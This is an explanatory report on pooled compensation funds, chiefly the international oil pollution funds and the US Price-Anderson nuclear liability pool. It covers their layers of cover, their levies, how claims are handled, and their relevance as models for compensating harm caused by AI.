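# Pooled compensation funds: paying victims without assigning blame

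## Ways to pay victims without first settling who was at fault

A pooled compensation fund collects money from many members of an industry and can pay accident victims before a court decides whether a particular company was careless. Two such systems have run for decades. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, an intergovernmental organisation, have paid £823 million since 1978 to people and governments harmed by tanker spills, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, makes the owners of all large nuclear reactors share the cost of a severe accident at any one of them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines nuclear and vaccine compensation schemes as possible models for compensating harm from artificial intelligence.

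### What a victim normally has to establish

An ordinary claim for damages depends on who did it, whether that party was careless, whether the carelessness caused the loss, how large the loss is, and whether the defendant can pay. Ability to pay is a practical matter, but a victim who wins on everything else will still collect very little if the defendant owns nothing.

Under fault liability, a party pays only if the victim proves that it was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff in a negligence case must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which usually means that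 the defendant could have anticipated the harm. All of this is easy to prove against a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone.

A hotel owner who finds oil on her beach would have difficulty recovering her losses through a negligence claim. She may not know which ship the oil came from. Even if she does, the shipowner holds the evidence of how the crew behaved. Her loss consists of cancelled bookings, and courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone than for injury or damaged property. The shipowner may also be a company whose only ship has sunk, and it may have no other assets to pay her with.

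Tran describes a similar problem for people harmed by AI systems. The systems are opaque, and several firms, often in different countries, may have built, adapted and deployed them. A claimant therefore struggles to show what went wrong, let alone that anyone was negligent.

### Strict liability, insurance and caps

Under strict liability, a named party must pay for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. A tanker owner, for example, owes compensation for spilled oil even when the crew made no mistake. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the owner is exempt only if it proves that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or that all of it resulted from a third party's sabotage or from public authorities' negligence in maintaining lights and other navigational aids.

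Some forms of strict liability require victims to prove more. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant need not prove carelessness but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may be nearly as hard to prove as negligence when the product is complicated. Courts must therefore presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

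Channelling is a legal rule that simplifies the question of who was responsible by directing all claims to one party, usually the operator or owner. In June 2024 the dredger *Vox Maxima* and the tanker *Marine Honour* collided at a terminal in Singapore. Under the oil conventions, victims claim from the tanker's registered owner or its insurer without working out which vessel was to blame. They cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors. But they can still claim against the dredger's owner under other law, and the tanker's owner may also try to recover its money from the dredger's owner. Channelling also has a moral drawback. Tran recounts that Germany and Austria objected to it during the drafting of the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear liability, partly out of concern that a negligent party other than the operator would never have to answer for what it did.

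None of this helps if the liable party has too little money. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it could cause, and the part it cannot pay for gives it no reason to take care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. Suppose a $500 precaution lowers the chance of that accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but it saves him only $300 in expected losses, so he does not take it.

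In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. A party that is indifferent to risk and whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so takes less care.

Such a party also has little reason to buy insurance. If the man with $30,000 bought cover for the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may sensibly buy none. This is why strict liability so often comes with compulsory insurance. Faure, in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, treats the injurer's possible insolvency as the major argument for requiring it. A tanker that carries more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

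The insurance is limited because liability is capped. A liability cap is the most a liable party has to pay for one accident. For the owner of a tanker of up to 5,000 gross tons, the cap is about $6 million, unless someone proves that the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Even a rich owner pays nothing for harm above the cap, so a cap can weaken the motive to take care, just as a lack of assets can.

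Governments accepted caps on tanker owners' liability as one of the conditions for making the owners strictly liable, according to *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*, a legal commentary on the oil treaties. Under the same bargain, cargo owners were to bear the rest of the damage through an international fund. The European product directive, by contrast, forbids caps on what an injured person can claim. But a bankrupt manufacturer pays nothing with or without a cap, and the directive allows member states to compensate its victims through special schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

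### What a fund adds

The oil and nuclear systems still name a liable owner or operator, which pays the first layer of compensation, usually through its insurer. The pool pays only above that layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the first layer at $500 million of insurance for each US nuclear site, above which the owners of 95 reactors contribute up to about $15 billion. The site's own insurance is therefore roughly 3 per cent of the total. In the oil system, the owner's layer ranges from about 2 per cent of the main fund's $270 million ceiling for a small tanker to 44 per cent for the largest.

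The main oil fund, the 1992 Fund, pays when the shipowner has a valid exemption, when the shipowner and its insurance cannot cover what it owes, or when the damage exceeds the cap on the shipowner's liability. This compensation is no-fault, so claimants must prove their loss and its cause but not that anyone was careless. A fisher with oiled nets has to show the nets and connect them to the spill. Our hotel owner can claim for her lost bookings.

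Proving the cause and size of each loss still takes a lot of work. After the tanker *Princess Empress* spilled oil in the Philippines in February 2023, claimants filed 40,842 claims, most of them from the fishing industry. According to the IOPC Funds, 36,873 had received a payment and 3,503 had failed by the end of 2025.

A state fund can go further, since a government may choose to pay victims regardless of who caused the harm or the state of that party's finances. Sage describes French guarantee schemes for victims of terrorism, hunting accidents and transfusions of contaminated blood. The Council of the European Union cites countries that compensate people injured by medicines that had no defect, whose product liability claims would fail.

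Tran finds considerable support among scholars for no-fault payment when AI causes harm, but much less for having governments underwrite it. The usual objection is that the public would carry the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran allows an exception where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits from it directly. The US Department of Energy's arrangement with the contractors that run its nuclear facilities fits this exception. The department covers their liability, up to $16.6 billion for one accident.

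| Question | Fault liability | Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Pooled fund | State fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Victim must show | Victim must find the party that the law makes liable | For oil, victim need only show that a tanker did it | Need not matter |
| Was it careless? | Victim must show | Removed | Removed for oil, though some funds keep it | Usually removed |
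| Did it cause this loss? | Victim must show | Victim must show | Victim must show | Victim must show |
| How large is the loss? | Victim must show | Victim must show | Victim must show | Victim must show |
| Can the defendant pay? | Victim's risk | Yes, up to the insured sum | The fund pays, up to its limit | The state pays, up to what it has promised |

### No fault needed, and nobody named

A scheme can pay without a finding of carelessness, or without knowing who caused the accident, and neither implies the other. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which collects levies from insurers, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Because there is nobody to sue, the Bureau investigates and decides the claim, and a dissatisfied claimant can appeal to an arbitrator. But the Bureau's *Notes for guidance* describe a scheme for the victims of *negligent* drivers, so a pedestrian who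 ran into the path of a careful driver would have no good claim, even if the driver then disappeared. Under strict liability, by contrast, it does not matter how careful the tanker owner was, but somebody has to identify the tanker.

The 1992 Fund can compensate victims of an oil spill even if they cannot identify the ship responsible. In February 2021, tar began washing up along more than 100 miles of coast in Israel and Lebanon. Israel's environment minister blamed Iran. Investigators narrowed the search to four tankers and had one likely culprit, but too little evidence to go to court. The Fund's director told the trade newspaper Lloyd's List that a ship had probably been washing out its tanks (*Israel mystery spill was 'tank washing not terrorism', says IOPC head*, 2022). In March 2022 the governing bodies accepted the case as a "mystery spill", which obliged the Fund to pay claims up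 to a total of $295 million. Claimants still have to prove that the oil came from a tanker.

The barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024. The vessel is known, but at the end of 2025 the IOPC Funds still had no definite information about who had really owned it, and it had no insurer. By then the 1992 Fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (some US$6.5 million). *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody can find, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay, and the *Gulfstream*'s owner may well be both.

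### Who pays into a pool, and when

Price-Anderson charges reactor operators, the businesses that create the risk. The oil funds charge those that benefit from the shipping of oil. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes by sea in a year contributes, whether or not it owns a ship. The contributors may be far from the damage. Trinidad and Tobago, where the *Gulfstream* sank, recorded no oil receipts of that kind in 2024. In Britain, insured motorists pay for the victims of hit-and-run drivers through a levy passed on in their premiums.

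Taxpayers can cover the liabilities of private companies as well as those of government contractors. For US reactors below 100 megawatts, which are outside the industry pool, the federal government pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Who pays matters for safety as well as fairness, because reactor owners have far more control over reactor safety than taxpayers do.

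A fund that collects its money before an accident has cash ready, but somebody must guess how much it will need. The oil funds collect some money before accidents and some after. They charge a levy each year for the payments they expect the following year, and open a separate account when a spill turns out to be expensive. In November 2025 their assembly levied £15 million for the *Marine Honour* spill, 17 months after the collision.

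The Price-Anderson pool collects nothing in advance. After an accident, reactor owners owe an insurance payment, called a retrospective premium, of up to $158 million per reactor. They need not pay more than $24.7 million of it in any one year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive. The Congressional Research Service points out that this annual limit protects the owners' finances but may slow payments to the public. Victims also depend on the owners still being solvent when payments are due.

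In all these pools, others pay part of the cost of a company's accident. The company therefore loses less by admitting the accident and may admit it sooner. But it may also take less care to prevent accidents, because it pays less for them.

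## How the international oil pollution funds raise and pay out money

On 28 February 2023 the *Princess Empress*, a small tanker carrying 800,000 litres of fuel oil, suffered an engine failure and sank in rough seas off the Philippine island of Mindoro. The oil spread along a coast where many people live from small-scale fishing. By March 2026 claimants had received 2.79 billion Philippine pesos (about £41.6 million), according to an update the IOPC Funds (2026) prepared for their member states. The tanker's insurer pays part of this sum, and companies that receive oil by sea, nearly all of them outside the Philippines, pay the rest.

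### Three layers of compensation

The owner's insurer pays first, up to a cap that depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The treaties set the cap in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit of account based on a basket of major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.33 at the end of March 2025.

The IOPC Funds give the cap as SDR 4.51 million for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus SDR 631 for each further ton. It stops rising at 140,000 tons, where it stands at SDR 89.77 million ($119 million). The *Bow Jubail*, a tanker of 23,196 gross tons that hit a jetty in Rotterdam in 2018, therefore had a cap of

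4,510,000 + 631 × (23,196 − 5,000) = SDR 15,991,676,

or about $21 million. The formula takes no account of how much oil escapes or what it damages. At 508 gross tons, the *Princess Empress* had the same cap as a ship almost ten times its size, and the approved claims came to about eight times that cap.

The 1992 Fund pays next, until total compensation for the spill reaches SDR 203 million ($270 million). The Supplementary Fund, which opened in 2005, can then raise the total to SDR 750 million ($997 million). Because each ceiling includes earlier payments, the 1992 Fund could add at most about SDR 187 million to the owner's SDR 16 million for the *Bow Jubail* spill. If an owner and its insurer both refuse to pay, as they did after the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, the 1992 Fund pays their share too.

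The third layer, the Supplementary Fund, is optional for governments, and no spill has yet involved it. The Philippines has not joined it, so victims of the *Princess Empress* spill could not have received more than SDR 203 million in total.

### What a claimant must show, and by when

A claimant must show a loss caused by contamination within a member state's territory, territorial sea or exclusive economic zone. The oil must be persistent, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, and must come from a tanker. Gasoline spills do not qualify because gasoline mostly evaporates.

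The covered losses include clean-up costs, damaged property and lost income. The rules are narrower for harm to nature itself. The *Princess Empress* spill affected mangroves on the island of Semirara. The system pays for reasonable work to restore them and for profits that people lost because of the damage, but not for the value of the mangroves themselves.

The system also pays for reasonable steps to prevent pollution, even if no oil escapes, if the threat was grave and imminent. A port authority can therefore send help to a damaged tanker without the risk of being denied reimbursement just because no oil spilled.

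The 1992 Fund has fewer defences than the shipowner. It pays nothing if the damage happened outside its member states or resulted from an act of war or a spill from a warship, or if the claimant cannot prove that a tanker was involved. A grave natural disaster or an act of sabotage can free the owner from liability, but the Fund must still pay. This matters because a fisher loses as much whether a hurricane wrecks the tanker or a tired officer runs it aground.

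Much of the legal argument is about what counts as a tanker. In 2009 the barge *Redfferm* sank at Lagos while taking fuel oil from a seagoing tanker to a power plant. According to *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, a maritime lawyers' account of the November 2025 meetings from Comité Maritime International, the Fund rejected the resulting claims in 2014. It argued that the barge was not a ship under the treaty, that the claimed losses did not match other records, and that claimants had not proved who they were or what work they did. In 2022 a Nigerian judge awarded the claimants more than $97 million against the owners and charterers of the two vessels. Appeals followed, and the Fund has paid nothing.

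A no-fault system can still be slow when the parties dispute whether it applies. In the *Bow Jubail* case, the owner argued that the tanker treaty did not apply. The ship could carry either oil or chemicals, and a different treaty covers fuel spills from chemical tankers. The Dutch courts applied the tanker treaty because the owner had not proved that the tanks were free of oil residue. Claimants filed 44 claims with a court-supervised assessor in August 2024, six years after the spill, and the Fund had paid 19 of them by the end of 2025.

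To reduce such disputes, the Fund's assembly agreed in November 2025 that "residues" means remnants of persistent oil large enough to pose a material pollution risk. If a ship's oil record book shows a full cleaning and the master has countersigned it, the book now counts as initial evidence that no residues remain.

Claimants have three years to reach a settlement or go to court, and the liability treaty also bars any action begun more than six years after the incident. They must sue in the country where the damage occurred. Most claimants never need to sue, but the deadline can force a lawsuit that neither side wants. In January 2026, a month before the *Princess Empress* deadline, officials of the Fund met Philippine government agencies and encouraged them to sue the Fund. Seven agencies did, and the Fund still hopes to settle with them.

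### Forty thousand claims from one small tanker

The Fund and the ship's insurer, the Shipowners' P&I Club, opened a joint claims office in Calapan, the provincial capital, a month after the sinking. A P&I club is a mutual insurer that shipowners run for one another. Because the two organisations shared an office and experts, a fisher did not have to work out which of them owed her money.

Many of the affected villages were hard to reach, so staff travelled to temporary collection centres and helped people fill in their claims in short individual interviews. They finished most of this work in the second half of 2023. By March 2026 the office had registered 40,869 claims, including 37,885 from the fishing sector.

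Few fishers could document what they had earned before the spill, so the Fund and the insurer hired fisheries experts from a local university to study how the oil had affected fishing in the area. They used the results to assess claims in groups, estimating losses for people in similar circumstances instead of requiring each person to prove the amount lost. This was probably the only workable method, but such estimates will overpay some people and underpay others.

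The study took until March 2024. In the meantime, the Fund and the insurer used a rougher assessment to make interim payments, starting in September 2023, of 117 million pesos to 8,825 fishers. Some of these payments turned out to be too high. Final assessments followed for 23,238 fishers, then for 9,030 fish traders who had nothing to sell while the authorities banned fishing, and then for a smaller group that included fish processors and marine farmers.

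Most claimants had no bank account, so the Fund eventually hired an international remittance company, but each round of payments still took months. By 12 March 2026, the Fund and the insurer had paid 35,097 fisheries claims, averaging about 32,700 pesos (£490) each.

Fishing accounted for 93 per cent of the claims but received only 41 per cent of the money. Another 59 per cent went to 52 clean-up claims, some of which the shipowner had filed for the contractors it hired. Tourism businesses claimed 126 million pesos, mostly without the minimum paperwork, and the assessors approved 12 million. The Philippine Coast Guard claimed 268 million pesos for its response, which the experts first assessed at 27 million while they waited for more information. Businesses and governments with weak evidence therefore do not always get the benefit of the doubt.

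The Philippines has had this kind of spill more than once. After the *Solar 1* sank in 2006, 32,466 people and organisations claimed compensation (IOPC Funds, 2026). The *Terranova* capsized in Manila Bay in July 2024 and had led to 41,516 claims by the end of 2025, which the Fund is handling in much the same way.

In 2025 the 1992 Fund paid £34.2 million in compensation and spent £2.6 million on experts, lawyers and other claims work and £5.5 million on administration, according to the IOPC Funds. Claims work and administration together cost about 23 pence for every pound of compensation.

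### Partial payment when claims may exceed the ceiling

If valid claims total more than the ceiling, the claimants share the shortfall in proportion to their losses. Because nobody knows the total in the first months, paying early claimants in full might leave the Fund too little for late ones. The Fund therefore pays everyone the same fraction of their approved claims until the total becomes clearer.

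If the ceiling is £200 million and claims might reach £400 million, the Fund can safely pay 50% of each claim. If it later becomes clear that claims will not exceed £250 million, the Fund can raise the payment to 80% and send earlier claimants the difference. The rule is fair between claimants but hard on anyone who needs the money at once, such as a fisher who must replace his nets before he can work.

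After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, claims were likely to exceed the ceiling, then SDR 135 million including the shipowner's share. The Fund at first paid only part of each approved loss, and it raised the proportion as the total of claims became more certain.

The uncertainty affected the contributors too. The oil receivers paid £118 million for the *Erika* in four instalments between September 2000 and March 2003. They got £51.2 million back, but not until 2012 and 2014, according to the IOPC Funds' contribution records (2025).

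Governments have since raised the 1992 Fund's ceiling by half and added the Supplementary Fund, so the 1992 Fund should need to make partial payments less often. The *Princess Empress* claimants asked for about 4 billion pesos against a ceiling of 15 billion, so the Fund could pay approved claims in full from the start. A very large spill in a country that has not joined the Supplementary Fund could still lead to partial payments, as the *Erika* spill did.

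### How the levy works

The 1992 Fund sent invoices to 261 oil receivers in 2025. A receiver must contribute if it takes in more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil in a year. Oil counts each time it enters storage at a port after a sea voyage, whether from abroad or from another port in the same country, so a cargo that passes through two ports can count twice.

A general account pays for administration and for roughly the first SDR 4 million of the Fund's costs for each spill. If a spill costs more, a separate account for that spill, called a major claims fund, pays the rest. The assembly decides each autumn how much each account needs. Every contributor to an account pays the same rate per tonne, which is the amount needed divided by all the oil received in the relevant year.

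Contributors to a major claims fund pay according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill. For the *Marine Honour* spill of June 2024, that year is 2023. A company therefore cannot reduce its share by importing less after an accident.

In November 2025 the assembly approved four levies, payable by 1 March 2026. A refinery company that had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would have owed about £236,000:

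| Account | Total levy | Year of receipts | Rate per tonne | Bill for 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General account | £8 million | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* | £6.5 million | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* | £5 million | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* | £15 million | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
| All four | £34.5 million | | £0.0236073 | £236,073 |

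This works out at about a third of a penny per barrel. At the low end, Barbados reported 156,274 tonnes for 2024, just over the threshold, and the resulting bill for the general account was £865.

The bills vary widely from year to year. The first levy for the *Prestige*, which sank off Spain in 2002, was £75 million, or 5.5 pence per tonne, more than twice the combined rate of the four levies above. In 2020 the assembly charged nothing and covered the general account's expected deficit with a loan from money left over from another spill.

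The assembly can also approve a levy but collect only part of it at first. In November 2024 it approved £40 million for the *Marine Honour*, with £30 million due by March 2025 and the other £10 million to be collected only if needed. When the Fund has settled everything for a spill, it returns any money left over to the contributors, with interest. Contributors had paid £3.5 million for the *Osung N°3*, a 1997 spill that cost less than expected, and they received £3.7 million back.

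### Missing reports and unpaid bills

The Fund can bill a company only if it knows how much oil the company received, and it relies on governments to report this. 30 member states had reports outstanding at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic had not reported for 26 years, Syria for 16 and Albania for 12.

Because the rate is the total levy divided by the total oil, each unreported tonne raises the rate for everyone else. The effect is probably small. The 2024 levy calculation, which included estimates for missing reports, used a total about 20 million tonnes, or 1.4 per cent, higher than the figure states had reported by the end of 2025.

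Under a rule adopted in 2016, the Fund assesses a government's own spill claims but withholds payment if the state is two or more years behind with its reports, or has a contributor two or more years behind with its payments. The Fund pays once the state has corrected the problem. The rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. It does not affect claims from fishers or hotel owners, who have no control over their government's reporting.

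Since 2023 the Fund's director has also been able to send invoices based on estimates. Panama and Senegal have recently filed their overdue reports, and the Fund has billed the companies concerned.

In November 2025 the assembly strengthened the 2016 rule to deal with cases where a state's failure to report has cost the Fund money. According to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025), one delegation repeated its view that the treaties give the Fund no right to delay payment of valid claims, and another warned against undermining prompt compensation, especially for developing countries and small islands. The assembly agreed to judge each case separately.

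Companies that receive a bill had paid 99.58 per cent of everything levied up to November 2025. Their governments do not have to cover the rest unless they have volunteered to. Some of the debt is owed by companies that are unable to pay. Iran's delegation reported that banking sanctions had blocked several attempts to transfer the money, and the Fund has stopped charging interest on that debt.

The Supplementary Fund has stricter rules for governments. It treats every member state as having received at least one million tonnes of oil, and the state itself must pay the contributions on any shortfall. IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026) counts ten states below the minimum, including Hungary and Slovakia, which have no coast. The minimum prevents states from getting the extra cover without contributing. It has cost these states very little, since the Supplementary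 Fund has never had to pay a claim.

### Why shipowners reimburse the funds

The system was meant to divide the cost of spills fairly between the shipping and oil industries. The Supplementary Fund upset the balance, because oil receivers alone finance it. In October 2005 shipowners promised the 1992 Fund's assembly that they would sign binding contracts to keep the overall shares about equal. Skuld's *STOPIA 2006*, an insurer's copy of one of these contracts, describes the promise. The shipowners also wanted more governments to join the Supplementary Fund, according to another insurer, West P&I.

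The Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) raises the payment cap for owners of smaller tankers to SDR 20 million ($27 million). London P&I Club's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006 (STOPIA 2006)* (2006) sets the upper size limit at 29,548 gross tons, the tonnage at which the ordinary cap reaches SDR 20 million. Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), the owner repays half of what the Supplementary Fund has paid.

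Neither agreement changes a victim's rights. The relevant fund pays the claims and then bills the shipowner. Joining is voluntary, but the fund can enforce the debt against a shipowner who has joined.

The agreements make a large difference to some spills and none to others:

| Tanker and total damage | Owner pays under the treaties alone | Owner pays with the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 gross tons, SDR 15 million | SDR 4.5 million (30%) | SDR 15 million (100%) |
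| Up to 5,000 gross tons, SDR 203 million | SDR 4.5 million (2%) | SDR 20 million (10%) |
| 140,000 gross tons or more, SDR 203 million | SDR 89.8 million (44%) | SDR 89.8 million (44%) |
| 140,000 gross tons or more, SDR 750 million | SDR 89.8 million (12%) | SDR 363.3 million (48%) |

In the last case, the owner would pay its ordinary SDR 89.8 million and half of the Supplementary Fund's SDR 547 million. Shipowners and oil receivers would then share the cost almost equally, though no owner has yet had to pay under TOPIA. Oil receivers would still pay most of the cost of a disaster caused by a small tanker.

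STOPIA has shifted some of the cost of spills from oil receivers to shipowners and their insurers. Compensation for the *Solar 1* will probably stay below SDR 20 million, so the oil receivers would pay none of it. The *Princess Empress* claims passed that limit, but the owner's side still bears about 53 per cent of the payments made by March 2026. It would have borne about 12 per cent under the treaty cap alone.

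Shipowners and oil receivers aim to share the total cost of all spills equally. Reviews take place every ten years, with one due in 2026. If a review shows that either side has borne more than 60 per cent of the total, the two sides must take measures to restore the balance. Standard Club's *STOPIA 2006 (as amended 2017) and TOPIA 2006 (as amended 2017)* (2017) explains that, since the 2017 amendments, each review must cover the data from all the review periods so far. A single expensive spill in an otherwise quiet decade is therefore less likely to trigger a correction.

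In late 2025 owners had 7,814 ships in STOPIA, nearly all through the International Group, an association of P&I clubs that together insure about 90 per cent of the world's tanker tonnage. The agreements do not help when a tanker outside the Group has no insurance or a worthless policy.

### Who belongs

The 1992 Fund's latest annual report lists 123 member states, of which 34 also belong to the Supplementary Fund. Both counts include the Solomon Islands, whose membership was due to take effect on 27 November 2026. Before joining the 1992 Fund, a government must accept the liability treaty, which makes tanker owners strictly liable and requires them to carry insurance.

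Two of the world's largest oil importers, the United States and China, are almost entirely outside the Fund. The United States attends meetings only as an observer, as do Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and China is a member only on behalf of Hong Kong. The Fund would therefore pay nothing for damage on the coast of Texas or near Shanghai, and it collects nothing on oil that companies unload there for use in the same country.

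Contributions are very uneven across member states. Companies in India received 17 per cent of the contributing oil in 2024, and those in Japan, South Korea and Italy together received another 27 per cent. In 38 member states, nobody received enough oil to have to contribute.

All the member states sit in the assembly, which sets the levies. A committee of 15 states approves settlements of claims. Seven of its members are chosen from the 11 states that receive the most oil, so governments whose companies pay the most have strong influence over how the Fund spends the money, though not a majority of the seats. A state cannot be elected to the committee if it has failed to report the oil it receives or if its contributors are behind with their payments.

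India has not joined the Supplementary Fund, although its companies are the largest source of money for the 1992 Fund. Before the November 2025 meetings, India submitted a paper proposing an international conference to revise the 1992 Fund's treaty. It withdrew the paper on the opening day and asked the assembly to consider it at a later session.

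## How the Price-Anderson Act bills every reactor owner for one accident

Oil receivers get a bill from their fund in most years. The reactor owners in the Price-Anderson pool have never had to pay, because no accident has cost more than the insurance on the site where it happened. If one did, every owner would owe the same amount per reactor.

### Adding up the layers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires each site with a large reactor to carry $500 million of liability insurance, however many reactors it has. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The policy pays for injuries, damaged property and evacuees' living expenses. Home and business policies in the United States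 exclude nuclear accidents, so people near a plant cannot claim on their own insurance.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the reactor owners divide the excess equally among their reactors, up to a maximum retrospective premium of $158.026 million for each one. The NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025. Of these, 94 were operating, and the other was San Onofre 1 in California, which still takes part. If a federal court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The most that the industry can owe for one accident is therefore:

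| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15,012 million |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901 million | $751 million |
| Total | | $16,263 million |

If damages exceed $16.3 billion, victims depend on Congress for further compensation. Congress has committed itself to considering more relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Critics call the $16.3 billion limit on the industry's liability a subsidy.

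The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion, over five times the limit. But it involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would owe the second layer three times. They would pay about $498 million for every reactor in the country. The $47.8 billion would still cover only a little more than half of the Fukushima damage.

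Owners owe at most $24.714 million per reactor per year, so the pool could raise at most about $2.3 billion a year.

These amounts were still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, the online text of the federal rules. The NRC amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the amounts. It must adjust the premium for inflation every five years, and the next adjustment is due in 2028. The last one, in 2023, raised the maximum by about a fifth, from $131.056 million, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

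### The same bill for every reactor

Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $2.5 billion, at $26.3 million per reactor. For each reactor, they pay $24.7 million in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. The charge for the damaged reactor is the same as for every other, about 1 per cent of the pooled money.

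An owner with a perfect safety record has the same maximum premium per reactor as one that the NRC has repeatedly penalised. The maximum is also the same for every reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts. A company's maximum bill therefore depends on how many reactors it owns. A company with ten could owe $1.58 billion before the surcharge, even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

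The one exception to counting by reactor is for small reactors. The NRC treats a group of them on one site as a single reactor if each can generate between 100 and 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for the owner of six large reactors.

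All these payments are for harm to the public. The owner must also carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The NRC added this requirement after Three Mile Island.

Because the pool collects nothing in advance, each owner must give the NRC a guarantee every year for the full retrospective premium. The guarantee can be a bond, a letter of credit or government securities held in escrow, but a certified financial statement is enough if it shows that the owner could raise the cash within three months.

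If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay the owner's share and recover the money later. The government then gains a claim on all the owner's property. If the NRC decides that the owner can afford to repay and the owner does not do so within 120 days, the NRC can suspend the reactor's licence and eventually cancel it. The oil funds can charge interest and sue a contributor that falls behind, but they cannot close a refinery.

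Victims may also have to wait because payments cannot exceed 15 per cent of the pool until a federal district court approves a plan for who should be paid first. Some radiation injuries take years to appear, so the court can set money aside for people who do not yet know they are ill. Early claims can also threaten to use up the oil funds' money for later ones, but most oil claimants know their losses within a few seasons.

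### How the industry replaced the government

In 1957, Congress wanted to ensure that money would be available for victims and to get private companies to build reactors despite the possibility of enormous claims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress that Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) prepared for the NRC. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for a site, and the government promised to pay the rest, up to a total of $560 million.

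It is not clear why Congress chose $560 million. When a Pennsylvania legislator asked about the figure, the state's insurance commissioner, Harvey Bartle, said he assumed it was a compromise and called it a "guesstimate", according to the transcript of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *Three Mile Island Hearing* (1979).

In 1975 Congress amended the Act to shift the government's share to the industry. Each large reactor now owed a retrospective premium of up to $5 million, so each new one reduced the government's share by that amount, and increases in private insurance reduced it further. By September 1979 insurers had begun to offer $160 million of coverage. At that level, the eightieth reactor would bring the government's share to zero, and each additional reactor would raise the total available to victims.

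| Layer | At the time of Three Mile Island, 1979 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | $140 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 68 × $5 million = $340 million | 95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | None | $0.75 billion |
| Promised by the government | $80 million | None for large reactors |
| Total | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

Congress has extended the Act five times. The latest extension, in 2024, allows the NRC to bring new reactors into the system until the end of 2065. If Congress let the Act expire, reactors already in the system would keep their cover for as long as they operate.

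### Paying the evacuees at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and families with pre-school children living within five miles of the plant to leave. The insurers' claims staff were at the evacuation centre in Hershey by 9:30 the next morning, according to testimony to the Pennsylvania House of Representatives.

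They could move this quickly because the insurance industry had drawn up an emergency plan years earlier, though it had never used the plan before. Staff brought printed forms and cheques, and state officials asked local banks to honour the cheques. At the peak, 51 claims representatives worked in the area.

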